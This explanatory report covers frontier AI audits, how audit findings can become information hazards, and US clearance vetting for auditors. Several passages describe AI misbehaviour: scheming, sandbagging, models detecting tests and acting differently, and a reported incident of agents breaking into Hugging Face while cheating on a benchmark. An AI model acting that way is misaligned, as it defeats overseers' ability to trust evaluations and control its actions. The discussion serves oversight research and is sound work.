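# Security clearances for AI auditors and the handling of dangerous audit findings

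## What does an auditor of a frontier AI model do and see?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and much of the evidence about their safety (how the company trained the model, the results of its own tests, how its safeguards work) stays inside the company. An audit is an examination of a developer's models, safeguards or practices by people outside the team responsible for them. To do it well, auditors need information the public doesn't have, and some of what they see or discover would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Governments have long used security clearances to control who sees secrets. A clearance is a decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Whether clearances suit AI auditors depends on what auditors do and learn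 in their work.

### Audits and the people who do them

Model evaluation is the most familiar part of an audit. Researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure the model's capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. In an adversarial test, the auditor tries to get past the model's safeguards or make it do harm. A developer that gets bad results can add protections, test again, or hold the model back.

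An audit can also examine the developer's governance (who decides that a model is safe enough to release, and whether staff follow the written rules) and its security (how hard it would be for a spy or an employee to steal the model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, divides the subject into models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, and treats security as part of all three. It recommends that auditors look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one part can still mislead. A company's flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions. Or the public service may be well defended while the training infrastructure is exposed, and a thief who takes the model can run it without the safeguards the auditor tested.

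Public bodies do some of this work. The United Kingdom has its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Independent research organisations also audit models, among them the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Commercial firms are joining them, some as embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works inside the developer for weeks or months with access to some internal systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has named the consultancy Accenture as its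 first, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that it is safer not to concentrate all oversight in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in this proposal.

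### How far in the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's outputs, much as a customer does. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025. Such access can still reveal a lot. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing the identity of the person supposedly asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when that person worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. An auditor can detect this pattern by comparing outputs, but explaining it is harder because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

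Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and perhaps samples of the training and testing logs. An auditor can use it to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. An auditor cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is unable to do the task or is holding back, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have partial access to internals when they investigate possible sandbagging.

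White-box access means seeing everything inside a model, including its weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). The aim is to learn both how a model behaves and why, a distinction Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) draws. Anthropic tried this out in a game, giving a model a hidden goal and asking four research teams to find it. According to Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment*, three succeeded, using methods that included interpreting the model's internal activations, manipulating prompts and analysing its fine-tuning data. The result shows that people who did not train a model can uncover a goal planted in it, but not how much white-box access helped, because manipulating prompts requires no view of the internals.

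Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that black-box methods miss latent risks. They also discuss the threats that deeper evaluation poses to auditors and to the developer's proprietary data when auditors work remotely.

### Why the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside auditors often received the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved at the end of training, shortly before the model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which internal agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo says that this behaviour arose much earlier in development and that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

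One of Apollo's general reasons is that a model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, for example by setting up an unauthorised copy of itself or tampering with the training of its successor. Another is that much of the risk depends on the controls and habits around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment and how staff react to alarming behaviour. No test of the model alone can measure those controls and habits.

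The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A model that has this ability and can also deceive might look harmless in testing and act otherwise once deployed, which is why Apollo Research (2026) had already asked for white-box access in May. Forkast reports that Apollo found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. Apollo declined to call this an improvement because the newer model might detect tests just as often but write about it less.

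What a fuller audit would have to establish is clearer from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial tests suggest it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
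- Any reasoning about subversion would come to light.

An outside auditor who has only the finished model can test only the claim about evaluations, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to detect that it is being tested) makes even that test less reliable. Checking the other claims requires training records, internal logs and conversations with staff. Apollo therefore proposes an embedded evaluator with the same access as an employee.

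Developers have moved some way towards this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that OpenAI had agreed to let a team of six from Apollo work inside the company for four months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's outside assessors may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. Apollo had been preparing for this role, so its argument partly promotes its own services. The point about internal use still holds, because nobody can assess a period of development by looking only at the end result.

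It is less certain that embedding auditors is the right answer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents without guidance are as useless as none. But he also expects embedded auditors to make friends at the company and find it harder to criticise them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, prefers to match the depth of an assessment to the risk, and thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. An early text from UK AISI describes a middle option of testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training overtakes the previous best or when a released model gains a new tool. This would catch more than a single test before launch and would not require permanently embedded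 auditors, but it would miss whatever happens between tests.

### AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ so much in depth that two reports of "no serious problem" may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An audit at a high AAL could therefore conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

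| Level | Duration | Access it assumes | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with its written reasoning and the option to switch off safety filters; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; the option to remove all safeguards; safety documents and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
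| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

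The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model under audit is the one customers actually get, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. An AAL-4 audit draws on how arms control treaties are verified and is designed for an opponent with money and a motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

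They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given heavy investment. Their dates are guesses, and they also attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. Apollo's four months at OpenAI seems closest to AAL-2, judging by its duration and its mix of internal data and staff contact.

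A 2024 proposal called for auditors to have security clearances. Brundage and colleagues mention clearances only at AAL-4, where they say auditors may need them and expect government involvement for access to national security information. But an AAL-1 auditor can already switch off the filters that block harmful requests, and an AAL-2 auditor can remove every safeguard and study how the model then behaves. An auditor can therefore learn something dangerous at AAL-1, three levels below the first mention of clearances.

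### What the auditor ends up knowing

The sensitive material an auditor may meet comes in three kinds, which differ in who suffers if it leaks.

The developer's secrets, typically things like training methods, are commercial property. If a training method leaks, a rival gets for free what the developer spent heavily to work out, and the developer bears the loss. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Contracts usually protect these secrets through nondisclosure agreements and liability for breaches. An auditor can often keep the secrets and still be useful by examining the sensitive internals and reporting only the conclusion, as Apollo Research recommends for reviews of training.

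An auditor may need a government's classified information to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessors particularly valuable in classified areas, because developers may lack the data and expertise to test their models there. A leak of classified information would harm the state that holds it and the people that state protects. Governments therefore use security clearances and the need-to-know rule, which limits a cleared person to the information a given task requires.

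A hazardous finding is an audit result that would help someone misuse a model if it became known. Suppose an auditor discovers a reliable way past the safeguard that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon. The auditor now knows a misuse pathway, which is the set of inputs, settings or steps that would get harmful help from the model. A leak would embarrass the developer, but the people in danger would be members of the public who had no part in the audit. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone defeat them. But no settled rules cover the finding itself. A private auditor's discovery about a private company's model is not usually classified, and a nondisclosure agreement protects the company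 that asked for it rather than the public.

Model weights are a trade secret, but their theft would also endanger outsiders, because the thief could run the model without safeguards. Still, the usual debate about access concerns two parties, the developer and the evaluator. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) look for ways to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's unpublished tests. A hazardous finding also affects the public, which benefits when auditors search thoroughly but suffers if what they find leaks.

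More thorough audits also involve more people. AAL-3 assumes many subcontractors working under a lead auditor, and AAL-4 assumes several separate teams with full access to the company. Each additional person may catch something the others missed, but could also leak details of how to misuse the model or have those details stolen. This raises the question of who should get access, and on what terms.

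## How can audit findings help someone misuse a model?

The more harm a leaked audit result could do, the more carefully the people who see it need to be chosen. This kind of danger is usually called an "information hazard". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Limiting the definition to true information suits audits, since a mistaken claim about how to defeat a safeguard would mostly waste an attacker's time.

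Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can enable harm, three of which are relevant to audit findings. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop without the details. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who learns which ones worry experts has far fewer to consider.

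An audit can create all of these hazards. The exact text that gets a model to help with an attack is data. A remark that a certain broad approach works on a certain model is an idea, and a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct the rest. A headline about one company's model being unusually good at virology draws attention even if the article contains no method. Adversarial tests aim to find a model's greatest vulnerabilities, and Bostrom observes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

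Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An audit report that conspicuously omits its biology results could have a similar effect.

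### What different audit outputs give away

Audit outputs range from those that are safe to publish to those that are dangerous even when sent to one person. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing.

| Output | What a reader learns | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the model crossed a threshold | A method, and nearly everything else |
| Success rate | How often attempts worked, and so which model is the easier target | A method |
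| Description of a weakness | The kind of approach that works | The exact inputs, and the skill to find them |
| Full transcript | Every step of an exchange, perhaps with the harmful answer | Practical means |
| Working input | Something to copy and reuse | Access to the model, and practical means |
| Test questions with answers | Expert answers to dangerous questions | Practical means, but no AI model |
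| Unpatched software flaw that the model found | A way into other people's computers | Some hacking skill, but no AI model |

The order is a judgement, and some cases won't fit it. A transcript of a failed attempt may be harmless, and a description of a weakness can be precise enough to use as a working input. The developer can't make the items in the last two rows safe by fixing its model. The same is true of a harmful answer in a transcript, because once the text is out, people can use it even if the model would no longer produce it.

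The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives a broadly similar ranking for biology. It puts overall risk levels, accuracy scores and outlines of the methods in a public tier. Detailed threat models and in-depth methods go only to trusted networks of researchers, developers and government agencies. Specific vulnerabilities and private test data stay with the few parties who need them to make decisions. The scheme makes sense even without the commercial reasons the Forum's members have to keep their models' flaws quiet.

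The Forum marks eight of its eighteen categories with an asterisk to show that the right tier may depend on the result. For example, naming the tested model is normally good practice, but the Forum advises against it when the results show that the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. So at the start of an audit, neither the auditor nor whoever decides what vetting the auditor needs can be sure how sensitive the report will be.

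In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) treat adversarial test results as more sensitive the more they reveal ways to misuse a model. They also mention a concern that sensitive test results could end up in the training data of later models.

Experts disagree especially about whether to publish the techniques that auditors use to get the best performance out of a model, such as extra training or added tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that competing parties share an interest in some research on testing for dangerous capabilities, but that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts want developers to publish such techniques, because other researchers need them to interpret and reproduce a result, but it found too little consensus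 to put them in the public tier.

Riskier audit materials are often better evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recognises that full transcripts of a developer's internal tests would help outside evaluators spot incorrect methods and misleading results, but might also reveal hazardous information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that detailed reports are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities, but also let readers judge whether the developer's response is good enough.

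Redaction (removing passages before a report goes to a wider group) can sometimes ease the conflict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with an invented test question. It blacks out the pathogen, the trait under discussion and about a thousand words of laboratory procedure. A reader can still see the type of task, how much detail a good answer needed, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. These details are enough to form a view of the test without helping someone build a weapon.

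### When a leak adds to the risk

Even a very revealing output may be harmless in practice. A leaked finding makes misuse more likely only if all of these conditions hold:

- The finding is specific enough to repeat.
- The weakness is still open, or it carries over to other models.
- The reader did not already have the information.
- The reader has the model and the other means that the misuse requires.

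*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, offers a test from biology for how specific information must be to be dangerous. It reserves its strongest label for information that someone could misapply, with minor or no modification, to threaten public health or national security on a broad scale. Whether an audit finding is specific enough to misuse depends largely on the reader. A one-paragraph description of a weakness may be useless to a beginner but sufficient for someone who studies AI safeguards for a living, so an auditor who worries only about beginners will publish too much.

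A weakness may be open one day and closed the next, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for every user at once. But the fix may block one exact input and miss close variants, and it doesn't protect other companies' models that have the same weakness. An auditor who confirms that the original input no longer works therefore hasn't shown that the weakness is fully closed.

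Auditors often don't know whether an attacker already had access to the information. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current adversarial testing because the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as a web search. A model's answer may look alarming but be no more useful than a library book. Human uplift studies address this by comparing people who use a model with people who have only the usual tools. Without such a comparison, an auditor who calls a finding hazardous is partly guessing. Even if the information is public, the attention hazard remains, because an audit report would single it out.

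Atanda and colleagues borrow a scheme from military strategy that separates ends (the outcome), ways (the course of action that leads to it) and means (the resources it takes). A leaked finding mostly supplies a way, so someone who wants to misuse it still needs the means. They describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began an anthrax weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group assembled a rudimentary laboratory and started growing the bacterium, but never carried out its plan for large-scale dissemination. The case supports Atanda and colleagues' warning about unrestricted publication, since the papers gave the group somewhere to start, but it also shows that published methods were not enough.

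AI may weaken that protection, because a model can supply some of the missing skill. McCaslin and colleagues describe a sample threat model in which a small group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, and specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A model could coach the group past that barrier. An audit finding that unlocks such coaching could therefore supply part of the ability to carry out an attack, as well as the method. Hacking has a lower barrier to begin with, because the attacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection.

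These conditions determine whether a leak adds any risk, but not how much. Atanda and colleagues rate likelihood and impact on five-point scales, then combine the ratings to place a project in one of four groups, from "no risk" to "critical risk". A modest chance of a mass-casualty attack can therefore rank above near-certain petty fraud, which seems right.

### Two findings compared

Two invented findings show how the conditions work together.

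Suppose an auditor gets a version of a frontier model with its safeguards removed, trains it further on specialist data, and discovers that it can solve laboratory problems as well as an expert. The auditor's report gives the score, the general field and an outline of the setup. If the report leaks, it adds little beyond an attention hazard. Two of the conditions hold, because the information may be new and there is no quick patch for what a model knows. But the outline isn't specific enough to repeat, and members of the public can't get the version without safeguards or train it further. They would also need a laboratory.

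Now suppose that another auditor, using the same chat service as any customer, finds a short piece of text that makes the model help with breaking into computer networks, and the draft report includes it in an appendix. Anyone who sees the appendix can copy the text and use it immediately, because the model is publicly available and the attack takes few other resources. A leak therefore adds risk within hours, unless the text is already circulating on criminal forums. The danger also passes sooner. Once the developer has fixed the problem, and other developers have checked that the text and close variants of it don't work on their models, the appendix is nearly harmless.

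The more dangerous of these findings came from the auditor with less access. Stein and colleagues point out that black-box evaluations require giving auditors less sensitive information, but this doesn't reliably predict how sensitive the findings will be. Customers can repeat anything a black-box auditor does to a public model, while a finding that depends on white-box access is often useless to people without it. Vetting auditors only by their level of access to the model would therefore protect the developer's secrets better than it would protect the public.

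### Has anyone exploited a published weakness?

There is little public evidence on how audit findings could help someone misuse a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that there is still no comprehensive system for publicly reporting incidents of people misusing or exploiting AI models. It also says that some of the threats it lists are hypothetical, and that its real-world examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations.

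Those examples establish some of the links in the chain. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate finding targets, stealing passwords and breaking into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. This shows that criminals use frontier models, but nothing in Hurel and colleagues' account suggests that this criminal learned how from published research. Earlier that year, outside researchers at Aim Security Labs found and made public a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant that could expose a company's private files, but Hurel and colleagues name no victim.

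The closest case to an audit leak began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak involved a model rather than an audit finding, but it shows that material can get out even when a company chooses who receives it.

None of these cases links a published AI weakness to an attack that used it. Because there is so little reporting, we can infer very little from this about how often such attacks happen.

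Better data are available for software security, where researchers have been finding and publishing flaws for decades and security companies record attacks as they occur. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. The effect was greater in periods with more reported vulnerabilities overall, so full disclosure could do more harm if AI models start to find software flaws in bulk.

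*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, a study of security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company, again found that immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to slightly more organisations, but it also found that the total volume of attacks fell slightly. The volume may have fallen because defenders also learned of the flaw sooner and made continued attacks less worthwhile.

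Both studies suggest that publishing a usable weakness speeds up its exploitation. This is probably true of AI models too, but the size of the effect is much harder to infer. Software companies release a patch and then wait for customers to install it, sometimes for months. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone in an afternoon, which should shorten the dangerous period. But a software patch usually repairs one identifiable mistake, while a model's bad behaviour may have no single cause to repair. The studies also count network attacks, which are common, so they provide little evidence about rare events such as a biological attack, where a single success would matter more than the average effect.

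### The case for openness

Some security researchers favour disclosing flaws in full and immediately, whether or not a patch is available (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*). These researchers argue that attackers may find the flaw by themselves, and that defenders who know about it can at least switch off the affected feature or watch for signs of an attack. Disclosure also gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

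Much of this applies to AI. If an auditor reports a weakness only to the developer, other developers whose models share it remain exposed, as do businesses that build products on those models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* acknowledges that managing these risks requires getting timely, actionable information to the right people. McCaslin and colleagues add that published test results give the outside world time to prepare, for instance by speeding up work on defensive technologies.

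They also argue that companies abuse secrecy. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and by their account the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer that can label any embarrassing result an information hazard can easily hide it.

Most of these benefits don't require publishing the weakness to everybody. An auditor could tell every major developer and the relevant government agencies about it, and publish the fact that the safeguard failed without publishing the input that defeated it. Competitors could then test their own models. But it is hard to decide whom to tell. Small developers, independent researchers and ordinary business customers are easy to leave out, and an auditor can't warn defenders it doesn't know about. The Frontier Model Forum warns against naming a vulnerable model, but says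 evaluators should name one that is already publicly available, because outside security experts may then be able to help.

Temporary secrecy works best when someone is using the time to fix the problem. With an open-weight model, whose developer has released the weights for anyone to download, a complete fix may be impossible. The developer can publish an improved version but can't make anyone delete the old one, and attackers have good reason to keep it. McCaslin and colleagues note that decisions to release weights are often irreversible. The Forum suggests that details of a specific vulnerability could be shared more widely after a patch, or after a set period such as 12 months, but copies of the model that people have already downloaded will still have the weakness when that period ends.

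For many findings about open-weight models, permanent secrecy would protect little. A person who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so an auditor's trick for getting past the safeguards adds almost nothing. Criminals have already customised open models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool from 2023 whose creator claimed to have built it by training the open model GPT-J on data about malicious software. The argument for permanent secrecy is strong when the finding is a tested recipe for making the model much better at designing weapons, because that would help even someone who already has the weights a great deal.

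Defenders in this situation need to know what the model can do. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders more strictly if it learns that a free model gives good advice on pathogens, but it doesn't need to know how to make that advice better. So the case for openness holds for findings about an open model's capabilities, but is much weaker for instructions on how to increase them.

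The best time to find such a problem is before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. OpenAI deliberately trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses to see whether it would reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities or for cyber capabilities. METR reviewed the methods and received details of the training data and tasks, along with transcripts from similar experiments on another model. This material is close to the recipe a hostile reader would want. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The threat model covered only actors with limited resources, so METR did not assess whether, say, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively and release a more dangerous version for others to build on. If someone discovered after release that this was possible, OpenAI could no longer withdraw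 the model, and a detailed public account of the method would mostly help people who wanted to try it.

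## What does a security clearance check, and what lighter vetting exists?

Someone has to decide who may see an audit's most dangerous findings. Governments already decide who may see military and intelligence secrets, and their most thorough method is the security clearance. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and operators of nuclear power plants must also check their staff, but those checks take less time than a clearance and exclude fewer foreigners.

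### How an American gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a US clearance independently. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026), a RAND guide written for the US government, explains that applicants must be US citizens and need a government agency to sponsor them for a position that requires classified access. People who work for a private contractor apply through their employer, which must show that a classified contract requires the access. Under the industrial security rules in the eCFR, contractors must request as few clearances as they can and must not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An audit firm therefore can't get its staff cleared in advance in case a developer needs them.

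The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, money, drug use and any police record. An incomplete or false answer often hurts an application more than the fact it hides. Walsh and colleagues give the example of cannabis, which applicants must report even if they used it in a state where it is legal, because federal law still forbids it. Past use may be forgiven, but current use generally rules a person out. Several frontier developers are based in California, where cannabis is legal, so this rule could affect the people who would audit them.

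The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most background investigations. DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process* says investigators may search the records of courts, police, employers, schools and creditors. They may also interview the applicant, and contact friends, relatives, neighbours, landlords and colleagues to confirm the applicant's history and ask about their character. Most agencies don't use a polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies do, and they may add a medical or psychological examination.

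Investigators gather the facts, and an official called an adjudicator makes the decision using 13 national guidelines. Three deal with loyalty to the United States and ties to other countries. The others cover money, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions, personal conduct, outside activities, use of computers, and the applicant's record of handling protected information. Very few facts disqualify someone automatically. Adjudicators weigh how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed, and they look for anything an outsider could use to pressure the applicant. For example, a bankruptcy after an illness counts much less against an applicant than gambling debts they are still ignoring.

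A favourable decision makes a person eligible for access, but before seeing any classified information they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, attend any required briefing, and have a need to know that information. Someone with a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines, for example, has no right to read a Secret file about satellites. Some categories of information, including intelligence material known as sensitive compartmented information, require a further decision by the agency responsible for them.

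The checks continue for as long as the person holds the position. Until a few years ago, investigators reviewed each clearance holder at set intervals. Continuous vetting has largely replaced those reviews. It uses automated searches of official records to alert security staff to events such as an arrest. Clearance holders must also report changes in their lives that could affect their eligibility. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Alerts can take a long time to resolve, and an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new contract.

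### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs gives DCSA's latest average times for contractors' employees, in days:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

An auditor who needed a Top Secret clearance would thus wait about eight months, twice as long as Apollo Research's whole pilot at OpenAI.

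Official figures often look much better than this because they cover only part of the process. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, gives 60 days for the group of cases that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the group that includes Secret, but it counts only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. For contractors' employees, the decision now takes longer than the investigation, although the council describes the investigation as the longest phase of vetting.

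It is also hard to tell whether clearances are getting slower. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret earlier in the year, when DCSA counted only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA now averages all cases, so some or all of the apparent increase could come from the new method. Using the older method, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an average of 206 days for Top Secret in early 2025. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* gives the goal as 114 days. GAO also found that Top Secret cases took increasingly long between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, whereas the Performance Accountability Council says that total times have improved since 2025. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports that the council changed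 its government-wide figure for Secret clearances in one quarter from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

DCSA's backlog grew from about 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. Some of the increase came from continuous vetting, whose alerts created more cases for investigators to resolve. The wait affects other agencies that need technical staff, such as CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, which had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

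DCSA hopes that AI will speed up the process. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that one DCSA official described using AI to make very small decisions that then go to a human. But if AI speeds up only the investigation, applicants will still have to wait for the decision phase, which now accounts for more than half of the average wait at both levels.

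An auditor who has already been vetted can start sooner. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Pentagon takes up to two days to accept a vetted worker who moves to a new organisation at the same or a lower level. A sponsoring agency can also let somebody start early by granting interim access once certain parts of the investigation have found no problems.

Interim access is risky because the rest of the investigation may turn up something serious. It can also last longer than intended. Homeland Security News Wire, citing a report by MS Now, describes a White House aide who worked for more than a year without completing the normal process. The president had authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months in January 2025, and the aide may have been among those who received it. If auditors had interim access and the investigation stalled, somebody would need to end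 that access on time, even in the middle of an audit.

### Clearing the organisation

An auditor who works for a private firm or nonprofit usually needs the employer to be cleared too. This second approval is known as a facility clearance, although it applies to the organisation as a whole and doesn't necessarily allow it to store secrets on its premises. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

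- The organisation must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.
- It must be organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories.
- It must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings.
- Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat programme must all be eligible for access themselves.
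- It must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that clearing it would go against the national interest.

Like individuals, organisations can't apply for a clearance themselves and need a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor them. A cleared AI developer could therefore, in principle, sponsor its own auditor for work on a classified contract, which would leave the auditor dependent on the company it was auditing. Organisations also can't advertise their clearance, so an audit firm couldn't use it to promote itself as government-approved.

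Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the organisation has 20 days to submit its papers. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* lists governance documents, an ownership chart, a security agreement with the government, a certificate about foreign interests and the names of key managers. DCSA also looks at the applicant's parent companies and private equity backers, so a start-up with several layers of investors may have far more to explain than its size suggests.

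The foreign ownership test covers control and influence as well as ownership. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* (2026), an organisation fails if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it uses it, to direct or decide the organisation's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power may come from shares, a contract, or influence over who sits on the board. Officials also consider how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government is involved, and the organisation's record of complying with US law.

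The test starts with the nine-question certificate about foreign interests. According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a "yes" to any question leads to a DCSA review, and the organisation's employees can't see classified material until the review ends favourably. The organisation can keep hiring in the meantime.

Foreign ownership doesn't always rule out a clearance. If foreign shareholders have too few votes to put anyone on the board, the board may only need to pass a resolution that excludes them from classified matters. If they are entitled to a seat but don't control the organisation, a cleared American outsider must join the board. A foreign owner with effective control may have to accept a minority of board seats, or transfer its votes to cleared Americans whom the government has approved. These measures can work for a defence manufacturer with a European parent, but they would be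 a heavy burden for an audit group with 20 employees.

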